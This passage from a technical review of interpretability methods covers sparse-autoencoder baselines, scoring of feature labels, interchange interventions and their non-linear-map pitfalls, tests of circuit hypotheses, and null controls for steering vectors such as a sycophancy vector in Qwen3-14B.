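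The most successful baseline, "soft-frozen", also lets directions move further than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With the limit at 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with such a useful direction, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so the finding does not depend entirely on the looser limit.

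The baseline with the random encoder is the most informative one for labelling, because a label describes where a feature fires. Only about 30% of that baseline's features had labelling scores above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. Labelling scores therefore fall when the firing pattern is random, although restricting the decoder barely changes them.

Some of the editing results are hard to interpret. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit with no effect would score (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, every version, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The baselines match the fully trained versions there because the edits hardly work with any of them.

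Probing has a different weakness. With 73,728 features to choose from, one of them will probably correlate with almost any concept by chance.

Fully trained autoencoders may stay close to their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues found that one autoencoder had reached most of its final reconstruction quality after 5% of training, when most of its directions had hardly moved. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports something similar for transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. Features that did not correspond to single neurons of the original network ended training with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random starting points.

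An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the features that generated them. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

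### Scores for wrong labels

A labelling score should fall when the label gets worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scoring measures by taking the correct concept for a neuron and corrupting the record of which inputs contain it. They either removed half the positive cases at random, to imitate a label that is too narrow, or doubled the number of positive cases by adding false ones, to imitate a label that is too broad.

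Most measures failed at least one test, often because features fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and a label that is too broad covers those 10 and 10 others. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on firing and non-firing inputs, is

(10/10 + 9,980/9,990) / 2 = 0.9995

The correct label would get 1, so the score hardly changes even though half of the label's predictions of firing are wrong. The F1 score, which also depends on the share of those predictions that are right, falls from 1 to 0.67. F1 passed both tests, as did plain correlation and three other scores.

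Correlation failed the test for overly broad labels when half the inputs were strong examples and half were random. A small random sample seldom includes the inputs that a broad label gets wrong. SAEBench builds its test sets from a similar mix. AUROC, the metric Heap and colleagues used, failed the same test. So the label "animals" could score very well for a feature that fires only on dogs.

A scorer might also do well without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. The software had marked an average of 1.9 words in passages where the feature fired and 3.6 in passages where it didn't. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the non-firing passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the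 labels. On 500 new features, a version without that number scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the models.

The language models don't seem to have used this clue. When Chen equalized the marks, the score changed by only 0.001 for the one model he could rerun exactly. The clue also probably doesn't explain the random-transformer result, since a scorer that relied on it should have done well on the noise control too.

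Chen then cut new passages at random positions, so that a feature's strongest firing could be anywhere in the passage, and swapped labels between features. The average simulation score over 49 features of GPT-2 fell from 0.331 with the right labels to 0.013 with the wrong ones. With a different scorer, it fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Labels can therefore be specific to their features. This is compatible with Heap and colleagues' finding, because a label can fit one feature and not another even if the network learned neither.

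Scores for individual features are much less reliable than averages. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. When they only reworded the labels, the share was 82–93% for detection and simulation but about 25% for fuzzing. When they drew new example passages, it was close to zero for simulation and at most 35% for any measure. A single good score is therefore poor evidence about an individual feature. Average scores were fairly stable across most conditions, so a comparison of averages such as Heap and colleagues' can still be informative.

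### Evidence of what training adds

Heap and colleagues claim only that average labelling scores can fail to reveal the difference between what autoencoders find in trained models and in random ones, not that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models. Entropy reveals part of this difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* proposes checking whether the same features reappear when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random seed. The features from the random GPT-2 did not reappear, despite their high detection scores.

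Trained networks also had fewer substantial connections between features than random ones in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which shares three authors with the random-transformer study. The paper measures how much each feature in a layer's output changes when each feature in its input changes. The difference between trained and random networks was modest for ordinary autoencoders and larger for ones trained to make such connections rare.

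Causal tests can be more demanding than the editing test above. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes one that uses sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with *Mary*. When researchers tried to control the answer by changing a few features, autoencoders with fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones.

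In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) reply directly to Heap and colleagues. An attribution graph shows which features influenced a model's answer to one prompt, and which other features they acted through. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", their procedure sorted 458 features into groups with names such as *Texas* and *Austin*. To test the names, they suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another, then checked whether Gemma-2-2B gave the second state's capital.

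For comparison, they did the same with random features from outside the named groups, matching the number of features and their distribution across layers. Only the connection with the concept differed. They tried several intervention strengths for both. The figures are the percentages of swaps that produced the intended answer:

| Type of question | Swaps | Named groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
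| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 |

A further control tested whether the named groups worked simply because they contained influential features. It used the most influential features in the graph, whatever their names, up to the same total influence. These succeeded in only 4.2% of swaps for state capitals and 4.4% for books.

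The choice of outcome mattered as much as the choice of control. If Birardi and Paulo had measured only whether the intervention disrupted the model's answer, the random features would have looked better than the named groups, because they suppressed the original answer more in three of the four domains.

This is strong evidence that the groups' names are specific to their concepts, at least for questions of this kind in one model. It doesn't validate each feature's label, since a group can work even if some of its members are mislabelled. Researchers also couldn't repeat the test on an untrained network, because it hasn't learned any capitals to swap.

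## Algorithms and circuits that can be fitted to any network

Researchers sometimes go beyond labeling what one feature responds to and claim that a network implements a particular algorithm, meaning that its internal values correspond to the algorithm's intermediate steps and affect each other in the same way. To test this, they change an internal value and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. This test should be harder to pass by accident than a probe's accuracy test, but that depends on how freely researchers can match the algorithm's steps to the network's activations.

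### Swapping a value between two runs

Suppose a network receives four items and must answer *yes* if both pairs match or neither does, and *no* if only one pair matches. One algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches, then compares the result with the right pair. Another stores a copy of the first item and does everything else in a single later step. Both give the right answer for every input, so we can't tell from the answers alone which one the network uses.

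We can distinguish them by swapping a stored value. The inputs (a, a, b, c) and (a, b, c, c) both have the answer *no*. We run each algorithm on the first input, but replace its stored value with the one from the second input. In the first algorithm, the stored value becomes "the left pair doesn't match". Now neither pair matches, so the answer changes to *yes*. In the second algorithm, the stored value is *a* for both inputs, so the answer is still *no*.

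To make the same swap in a network, we have to know where it stores the value. An alignment map specifies this. It is an invertible function φ that turns a layer's activation into another vector of the same length, in which certain entries stand for each of the algorithm's variables and any others are unused. The swap replaces one variable's entries and converts the result back:

new activation = φ⁻¹(φ(activation for input 1), with the variable's entries taken from φ(activation for input 2))

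The network then finishes its computation from the new activation. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

The simplest alignment map leaves the activations unchanged and assigns whole neurons to variables. A linear map rotates the activations first, so a variable can correspond to a direction spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a linear map φ so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted output. Researchers then measure IIA on new pairs of inputs and treat a high score as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

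### A map for any algorithm

Nothing in the definition requires φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
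- Every layer gives different activations to different inputs.
- In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. The paper shows that transformers, the networks behind current language models, almost certainly satisfy the second one when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding.

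It helps to think of the map as a look-up table. Since every input has its own activation, the activation works like a serial number. A complicated enough function could identify the input from it, compute whatever value the algorithm would have stored, and write that value into the right entries. After a swap, the entries may describe a combination that no input produces. The inverse map can then send this combination to an activation that makes the network give the required output, and the third assumption guarantees that there is one. The map therefore does the algorithm's work, and the network only has to keep inputs apart and be able to produce every output. (Pimentel, one of the paper's authors, had relied on the same property in the debate about probes.)

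Sutter and colleagues compare the result to extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data or that a map found this way would work on new inputs. They therefore also ran experiments, using a reversible neural network as a non-linear map.

A small network trained on the four-item task reached over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithms that compare pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the result of the comparison is easier to find in earlier layers. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

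Not every algorithm could be fitted in practice. For the algorithm that copies the first item, IIA stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the first item was still encoded in the activations and that the non-linear map was too small to use it.

### Perfect scores on random language models

The second task was the name task mentioned earlier, in which a model should complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with *Mary*. The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. If we swap in the variable's value from a sentence in which the giver was named first, the answer should change to *John*.

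Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. With a non-linear map, IIA was essentially perfect for models of every size when their weights were random. The theorem doesn't cover models with random weights, because they can't do the task. The two smallest models had lower IIA after training than before, perhaps because their activations had become harder to tell apart. For these two models, a randomization test with random weights as the null would give no evidence that the trained network implements the algorithm.

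The largest model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training. A map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA throughout, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Linear maps approached perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

The test sentences were new, but they used the same names as the training sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, IIA on the test sentences was low. This suggests that the map had learned something about the particular names instead of finding a variable that the model uses for any name. This simple control revealed a false explanation that testing on ordinary held-out data had not.

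### What a linear restriction restores

Restricting the map to linear functions makes IIA depend much more on what the network has learned. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map could not find the algorithm before training but could afterward, which is how a useful method should behave. But researchers need to justify the restriction, and they usually do so with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces, such as single directions. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map could miss those.

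They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A restricted map may miss a variable that the network uses, and an unrestricted one can find variables that the network doesn't use. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the features are linear. Otherwise the map's accuracy has to be weighed against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do this. The debate over probe size ended without an agreed answer to the same problem. They also think, intuitively, that the results on the largest model favour the linear hypothesis, but they can't justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so these maps may also learn part of the task.

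Linear maps can be useful even if the hypothesis doesn't hold for every concept. If a family of maps scores well on the trained network and poorly on random versions of it, with unfamiliar names in the test sentences, then a high score is informative even if the same family would miss other variables. These negative controls justify restricting the maps to linear ones without a general theory of how networks encode information. A low score is still ambiguous, since it could mean that the network doesn't use the variable or that it encodes the variable non-linearly.

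### A direction that opens its own pathway

Even a single direction, the simplest linear case, can give a misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction v:

patched activation = h₁ + (v · h₂ − v · h₁) v

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations for two inputs, and v has length 1. If the output changes to match the second input, this alone does not show that the network stores the relevant variable along v.

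Their example is a network that returns its input x unchanged. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output but is always zero in normal operation. Only the third carries the signal. Now patch the run for input 1 with values from the run for input 5:

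| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, third unit patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the diagonal of units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches produce the output for input 5, but in the last row the unit that normally carries the signal hasn't changed. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the patch transferred it to the dormant unit, which then affected the output. The intervention created a pathway that the network never uses on its own.

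Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with a name. Earlier work had traced the signal about the order of the names to certain parts of the model and found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. An MLP is a small network inside each layer. This one computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for one direction in those hidden values and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

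| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden values of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the MLP's entire set of hidden values didn't weaken the preference, but replacing one direction among them removed nearly half of it. Most of that effect depended on the disconnected part, which does nothing on its own. When Makelov and colleagues split the direction in the residual stream in a similar way, however, the part that later components could use still reduced the preference by 127.5%. They conclude that subspace patching can find real variables but needs further checks, such as removing the disconnected part of the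 direction.

They also argue that the illusion should be common. Whenever one part of a model sends information to another through the residual stream, any MLP between them is likely to contain a direction of this kind. A search could then find the same variable in layer after layer, whether or not those layers use it. The argument also applies to editing facts through small changes to a model's weights. Other researchers had found that such edits can work on layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, and Makelov and colleagues show that an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway.

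In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition can count even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves consider sound. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

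The first objection has some merit. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the three units in their small example is artificial, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer turns the illusory direction into the one that carries the signal. They reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components. It seems reasonable to rule out such rotations, because the disputed claim is about which component carries the information.

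The illusory direction changed only 4.2% of answers, so it would have failed a test that required high IIA. Makelov and colleagues argue that IIA is too strict here because several components may contribute to the answer, and three that each removed half of the preference would together reliably change the answer.

The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wu and colleagues argue, among other things, that the directions still let researchers predict and control the model. That is enough for someone who only wants to change the output, but not for an auditor who wants to know where the model normally stores a piece of information. For the auditor's purpose, the result for the whole MLP is good evidence that the direction is misleading.

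### Two copies of one signal

Other researchers start from the network and look for a circuit, a small subset of its components and connections that is responsible for a behaviour. They usually test a circuit by ablation, which means disabling everything outside it, for example by setting the other values to zero, and checking whether the behaviour remains.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a minimal example to show what this test can miss. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals the input. We can form four circuits by choosing which nodes to keep and setting the rest to zero. The last two columns show what each circuit predicts when X is 0 and we set one node to 1. The network's true output is 1 in both cases.

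| Circuit | Passes the ablation test? | Prediction with A set to 1 | Prediction with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | No | 0 | 0 |
| A only | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B only | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Three circuits pass the ablation test. Choosing the smallest still leaves two, and no general preference for simplicity can decide between them, because A and B have identical roles. Disabling one node at a time would mislead a researcher in the opposite direction, since removing either A or B alone changes nothing and both might seem irrelevant.

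Setting the nodes separately resolves the ambiguity. When X is 0 and A is set to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it doesn't include A. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result. Setting A to 1 is an interchange intervention, because it gives A the value it would have had for the other input. IIA can therefore distinguish circuits that ablation can't.

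In this example, we knew which interventions would distinguish the candidates. In a large network, a second pathway may be active only for some inputs, and nobody knows beforehand where to look for it. Until someone finds the right intervention, we should conclude from the ablation test that either pathway is sufficient.

### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tried removing each possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by dividing its activations into a range that stands for 0 and a range that stands for 1. The circuits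 had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm. Two different algorithms can therefore both have a perfect IIA in the same network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out at least about 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers,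 but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

The totals overstate how much the explanations differ. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network, and these use only six ways of dividing the neurons' activations into 0 and 1. Interpretations that share a division assign the same values to every neuron for every ordinary input. They differ only in what a gate would do with combinations of values that never occur. For example, a neuron may be an OR gate in one interpretation and copy its first input in another.

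But the remaining six do conflict. One neuron in the second hidden layer has its lowest activation when both inputs are 1, a higher one when both are 0, and its highest when exactly one is 1. If we set the threshold between the lowest and middle levels, the neuron computes "not both". If we set it between the middle and highest levels, the neuron already computes XOR, and the output layer has little left to do. Both accounts fit the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

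These networks are tiny, and large language models might be different. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. They again found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, so the ambiguity doesn't come from training.

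They suggest either accepting several explanations, as long as each is useful for prediction or control, or requiring more of an explanation, for example that it also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Preferring the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

### Published circuits against random ones

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but a published circuit can be compared with random ones. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six. Two were positive controls, from models that programmers had constructed to contain a known circuit. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models:

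- The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence.
- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a computer program.
- The name circuit completes sentences like the one about Mary and John.
- The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1973 to 19" with a later year.

Three strict tests checked whether the circuit does the task as well as the full model, whether removing the circuit leaves the rest of the model with no information about the task, and whether every connection in the circuit matters. The last test added random paths to the circuit and used the effect of removing a connection from those paths as the null distribution.

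| Circuit | As good as the full model | Nothing relevant left outside | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both constructed circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing either of the first two tests means only that the test found no significant discrepancy. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one, so a failure is more informative than a pass. The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 Small, while the induction and docstring circuits came from toy models.

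All four discovered circuits did well in a more lenient comparison with 100 random circuits. The name and greater-than circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits did so against random circuits containing 30%. The published circuits are therefore far from arbitrary. But a random selection will usually break some necessary connection, so this comparison is weak evidence on whether a different, carefully chosen circuit would do equally well. In fact, Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the published greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the name circuit, without making either less faithful to the model.

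They also tested the reverse, disabling the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. For all four discovered circuits, this did more damage than disabling random connections outside the circuit. But for the name and greater-than tasks, disabling the circuit also did more damage than disabling the entire model. This happened when they replaced the disabled values with values from a similar sentence, such as one with the year 1901 instead of 1973, but not when they set them to zero. The damage from disabling a circuit therefore depends partly on the replacement values, and Shi and colleagues conclude that this measure alone can't establish a circuit's quality.

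## Steering vectors compared with other directions

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it contradict users who are wrong. They usually name the vector after the concept they want it to control. To test whether the name fits, they compare the vector's effect with the effects of other directions.

### From pairs of texts to a vector

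A widely used recipe, contrastive activation addition (CAA), starts from pairs of texts that differ in the concept. Take sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. One text in a pair might be a user's mistaken claim with an answer that begins "No", and the other the same claim with an answer that begins "Yes". The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the last activation at one layer. The difference for pair i is

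dᵢ = activation for the "No" text − activation for the "Yes" text

The steering vector v is the mean of these differences over all n pairs, divided by its own length:

v = d̄ / ‖d̄‖, where d̄ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

While the model writes an answer, the researcher adds the vector at the same layer, at every position after the prompt:

new activation = h + c·v

The coefficient c sets the strength, and a negative c pushes the opposite way. The model's weights don't change.

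Averaging cancels what varies from pair to pair and keeps what the pairs have in common, which may include more than the concept. In this example, it also includes the difference between the words *No* and *Yes*.

The recipe also returns a vector for pairs that have nothing in common, just as TCAV returns one for any set of pictures. Suppose 128 differences each have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. Their mean has a length of about 1/√128, or 0.09. Dividing the mean by its length gives a vector of length 1, which the coefficient can then make as strong as any other vector.

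Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from personality traits to impersonating Marie Curie. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100, slightly above instructing the model to show the trait (87.9). For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and instructions scored 89.1. The size of the difference between a behaviour's positive and negative examples did not predict how well its vector worked (r = −0.045).

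### What a working vector might show

The weakest claim about a steering vector is that adding it changes the model's behaviour. Comparing outputs with and without the vector can establish this. A stronger claim is that the effect is specific to the concept, meaning that other directions of similar strength would not produce it. A third claim is that the model uses this direction when it processes the concept.

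A vector optimized for a chosen output can change behaviour without representing any concept. If g is the gradient of a score, such as the difference between the logits of two answers, with respect to the activation, then adding cv to the activation, for small c, changes the score by about c(v · g). For a v of fixed length, this change is largest when v points along g. So unless g is zero, some direction will raise the score for any answer the researcher picks. The researcher can compute this direction directly or search for it by gradient descent, without any pairs of texts that differ in a concept.

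A direction can separate examples well without controlling the behaviour. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that adding highly discriminative directions can cause the opposite behaviour. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) studied five traits in two models and found many geometrically distinct vectors with equivalent effects. They conclude that behaviour alone can show that steering works, but not what a vector represents.

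### Equal disturbance instead of equal length

The usual control for specificity is a random direction of the same length. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) argues that equal length does not make two directions comparable, because a model can be very sensitive to one and hardly respond to the other. It instead matches directions by how much each disturbs the model's predictions on unrelated prompts.

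For a given prompt, let p(w) be the probability of each possible next token w without the vector, and q(w) its probability with the vector. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

The divergence is zero if the vector changes nothing. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.1 if the vector shifts the probabilities of two words from 50% each to 71% and 29%. Luo and colleagues averaged the divergence over neutral prompts and a fixed span of 16 tokens, and called the result κ. For every direction, they adjusted c until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11, without using the behaviour scores.

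For small steps,

κ ≈ ½ c² (vᵀFv)

where F is the Fisher information matrix and vᵀFv measures how sensitive the predictions are to a step along v. Suppose vᵀFv is 0.2 for a steering vector and 0.002 for a random direction. With c = 1, κ is 0.1 for the steering vector but only 0.001 for the random direction. The random direction would lose the comparison mainly because it hardly affected the model at all. It needs c = 10 to cause the same disturbance.

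Once κ is fixed, the change in the behaviour score is approximately

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v · g) / √(vᵀFv)

Directions still differ in how well they line up with the behaviour's gradient, relative to how much they disturb the model's other predictions. The quality of the match depends on the choice of neutral prompts and the number of tokens, since a direction that hardly affects one set of prompts could disrupt another.

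### Three families of null directions

Luo and colleagues tested a CAA vector against sycophancy at one layer of Qwen3-14B. Over 128 questions, it raised the score, a difference between the logits of two answers, by an average of 4.23. They compared this with the effects of 320 directions from each of three families:

- **Random:** directions drawn from the whole activation space.
- **Top subspace:** random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most.
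- **Sign-randomized:** the mean of the same differences dᵢ, after flipping the sign of each with a probability of one half.

Flipping a sign is the same as swapping the positive and negative texts in that pair. A sign-randomized direction therefore comes from the same texts and procedure as the steering vector, but without consistent labels.

| | Random | Top subspace | Sign-randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
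| 95th percentile of effects | 2.35 | 3.84 | 4.12 |
| Directions that beat the steering vector | 0 of 320 | 0 of 320 | 4 of 320 |
| Corrected p-value | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Standard deviation of cosine with the steering vector | 0.014 | 0.338 | 0.577 |
| Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 | 0% | 7.8% | 25.3% |

The preregistered significance threshold was 0.01, after correction for comparing three families of directions. An initial run with 100 directions per family could not have met it, because the lowest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03. With 320 directions per family, the lowest possible value was 3/321, or about 0.009. The steering vector met the threshold against the random and top-subspace directions but not against the sign-randomized ones.

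The registered test also covered the questions on which steering worked worst. For each direction, the researchers took the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects. For the steering vector this was −1.5, so it pushed the score the wrong way on at least seven questions. The steering vector failed against all three families on this measure, so the whole test would have failed even without the four sign-randomized directions.

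### Why the four winners resembled the original

The four directions that beat the steering vector had cosine similarities with it of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80. To see how random signs can produce directions this similar, let u be the direction of the original mean, and let pᵢ = dᵢ · u be the component of each difference dᵢ along u.

The sign-randomized mean is (ε₁d₁ + … + εₙdₙ)/n, where each ε is +1 or −1. Its component along u is (ε₁p₁ + … + εₙpₙ)/n. This averages zero over many draws, with a standard deviation of

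rms(p) / √n

where rms, the root mean square, is the square root of the average squared value. The cross terms between different pairs also cancel on average, so the length of the whole sign-randomized mean is typically about

rms(‖d‖) / √n

The cosine is the component along u divided by the length. The √n cancels, and the standard deviation of the cosine is therefore about

A = rms(p) / rms(‖d‖)

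A measures how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the average direction. For this vector, A was 0.606, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.577.

Suppose there are 100 pairs, and each difference consists of 0.6 along a shared direction and 0.8 along a direction of its own, at right angles to all the others. In the original mean, the shared part is 0.6 and the individual parts combine to a length of 0.08. Randomizing the signs might typically give 55 pluses and 45 minuses, an excess of 10, which shrinks the shared part to 0.6 × 10/100 = 0.06. The individual parts still combine to 0.08, so the new vector has a length of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.06/0.1 = 0.6 with the shared direction. With 10,000 pairs, both parts would typically be a tenth as large and the cosine would still be 0.6.

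Random signs thus make the mean much shorter but don't necessarily turn it far from its original direction. Adjusting c then makes up for the lost length. On the real data, the cosines were spread almost evenly between −1 and 1, so some of the 320 draws were bound to be near-copies. Luo and colleagues checked the formula on 21 combinations of layers and text pairs from two series of Qwen models. The quantity A predicted the spread of the cosines well (r = 0.979), and their standard deviation was never below 0.44.

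They also grouped the 960 null directions by their cosine with the steering vector. The last column gives the average effect as a share of the steering vector's own:

| Average cosine | Directions | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 55 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 97% |

Orientation matters, since directions opposite to the steering vector reverse its effect. But a direction whose cosine with the steering vector is only 0.3 still produces nearly three quarters of the effect. Random directions all have cosines close to zero, so outperforming them is weak evidence that the steering vector's exact direction is special. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the three families of directions differ in more than their cosines.

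The resemblance doesn't invalidate the p-value of 0.016, because the randomization test is valid as long as the two texts in each pair would be interchangeable if there were no real effect. But the only directions that outperformed the steering vector were largely the same as it. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines alongside the p-value, which requires only the stored activations.

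They also tested optimized directions, which they made by combining the gradient of the behaviour score with a random direction at right angles to it, in known proportions. A combined direction with a cosine of 0.20 with the gradient raised the score by 4.27, slightly more than the steering vector did, and did better than 95% of the directions in each null family. A vector built to move the score on the sycophancy questions, without any contrast between paired texts, can therefore look as specific as a CAA vector. Beating the null families shows that a direction is unusually good at moving the score, but not that it represents the concept.

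### When the test passes, and what a failure means

As positive controls, Luo and colleagues also built vectors that make a model continue English text in French and, for a harder comparison, vectors for detoxification. Each test used 512 items and 999 directions per null family. The French vectors passed the complete test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In Qwen, the French vector raised the score by an average of 12.5, and even the 26th-smallest effect was 7.17. The detoxification vector passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

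These tests used a different sign-randomized family, with exactly eight pluses and eight minuses in each block of 16 pairs. This prevents an excess of one sign, which can make a sign-randomized vector resemble the original. These tests may therefore be easier to pass than the one the sycophancy vector failed. None of the three passes held in a check that slightly relaxed the assumption that the texts in a pair are interchangeable.

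A vector fails the complete test if it misses the threshold on either the average or the worst-case measure against any family. The researchers don't know how often the worst-case measure would miss a real effect, so they don't treat a failure as evidence that the vector has no specific effect.

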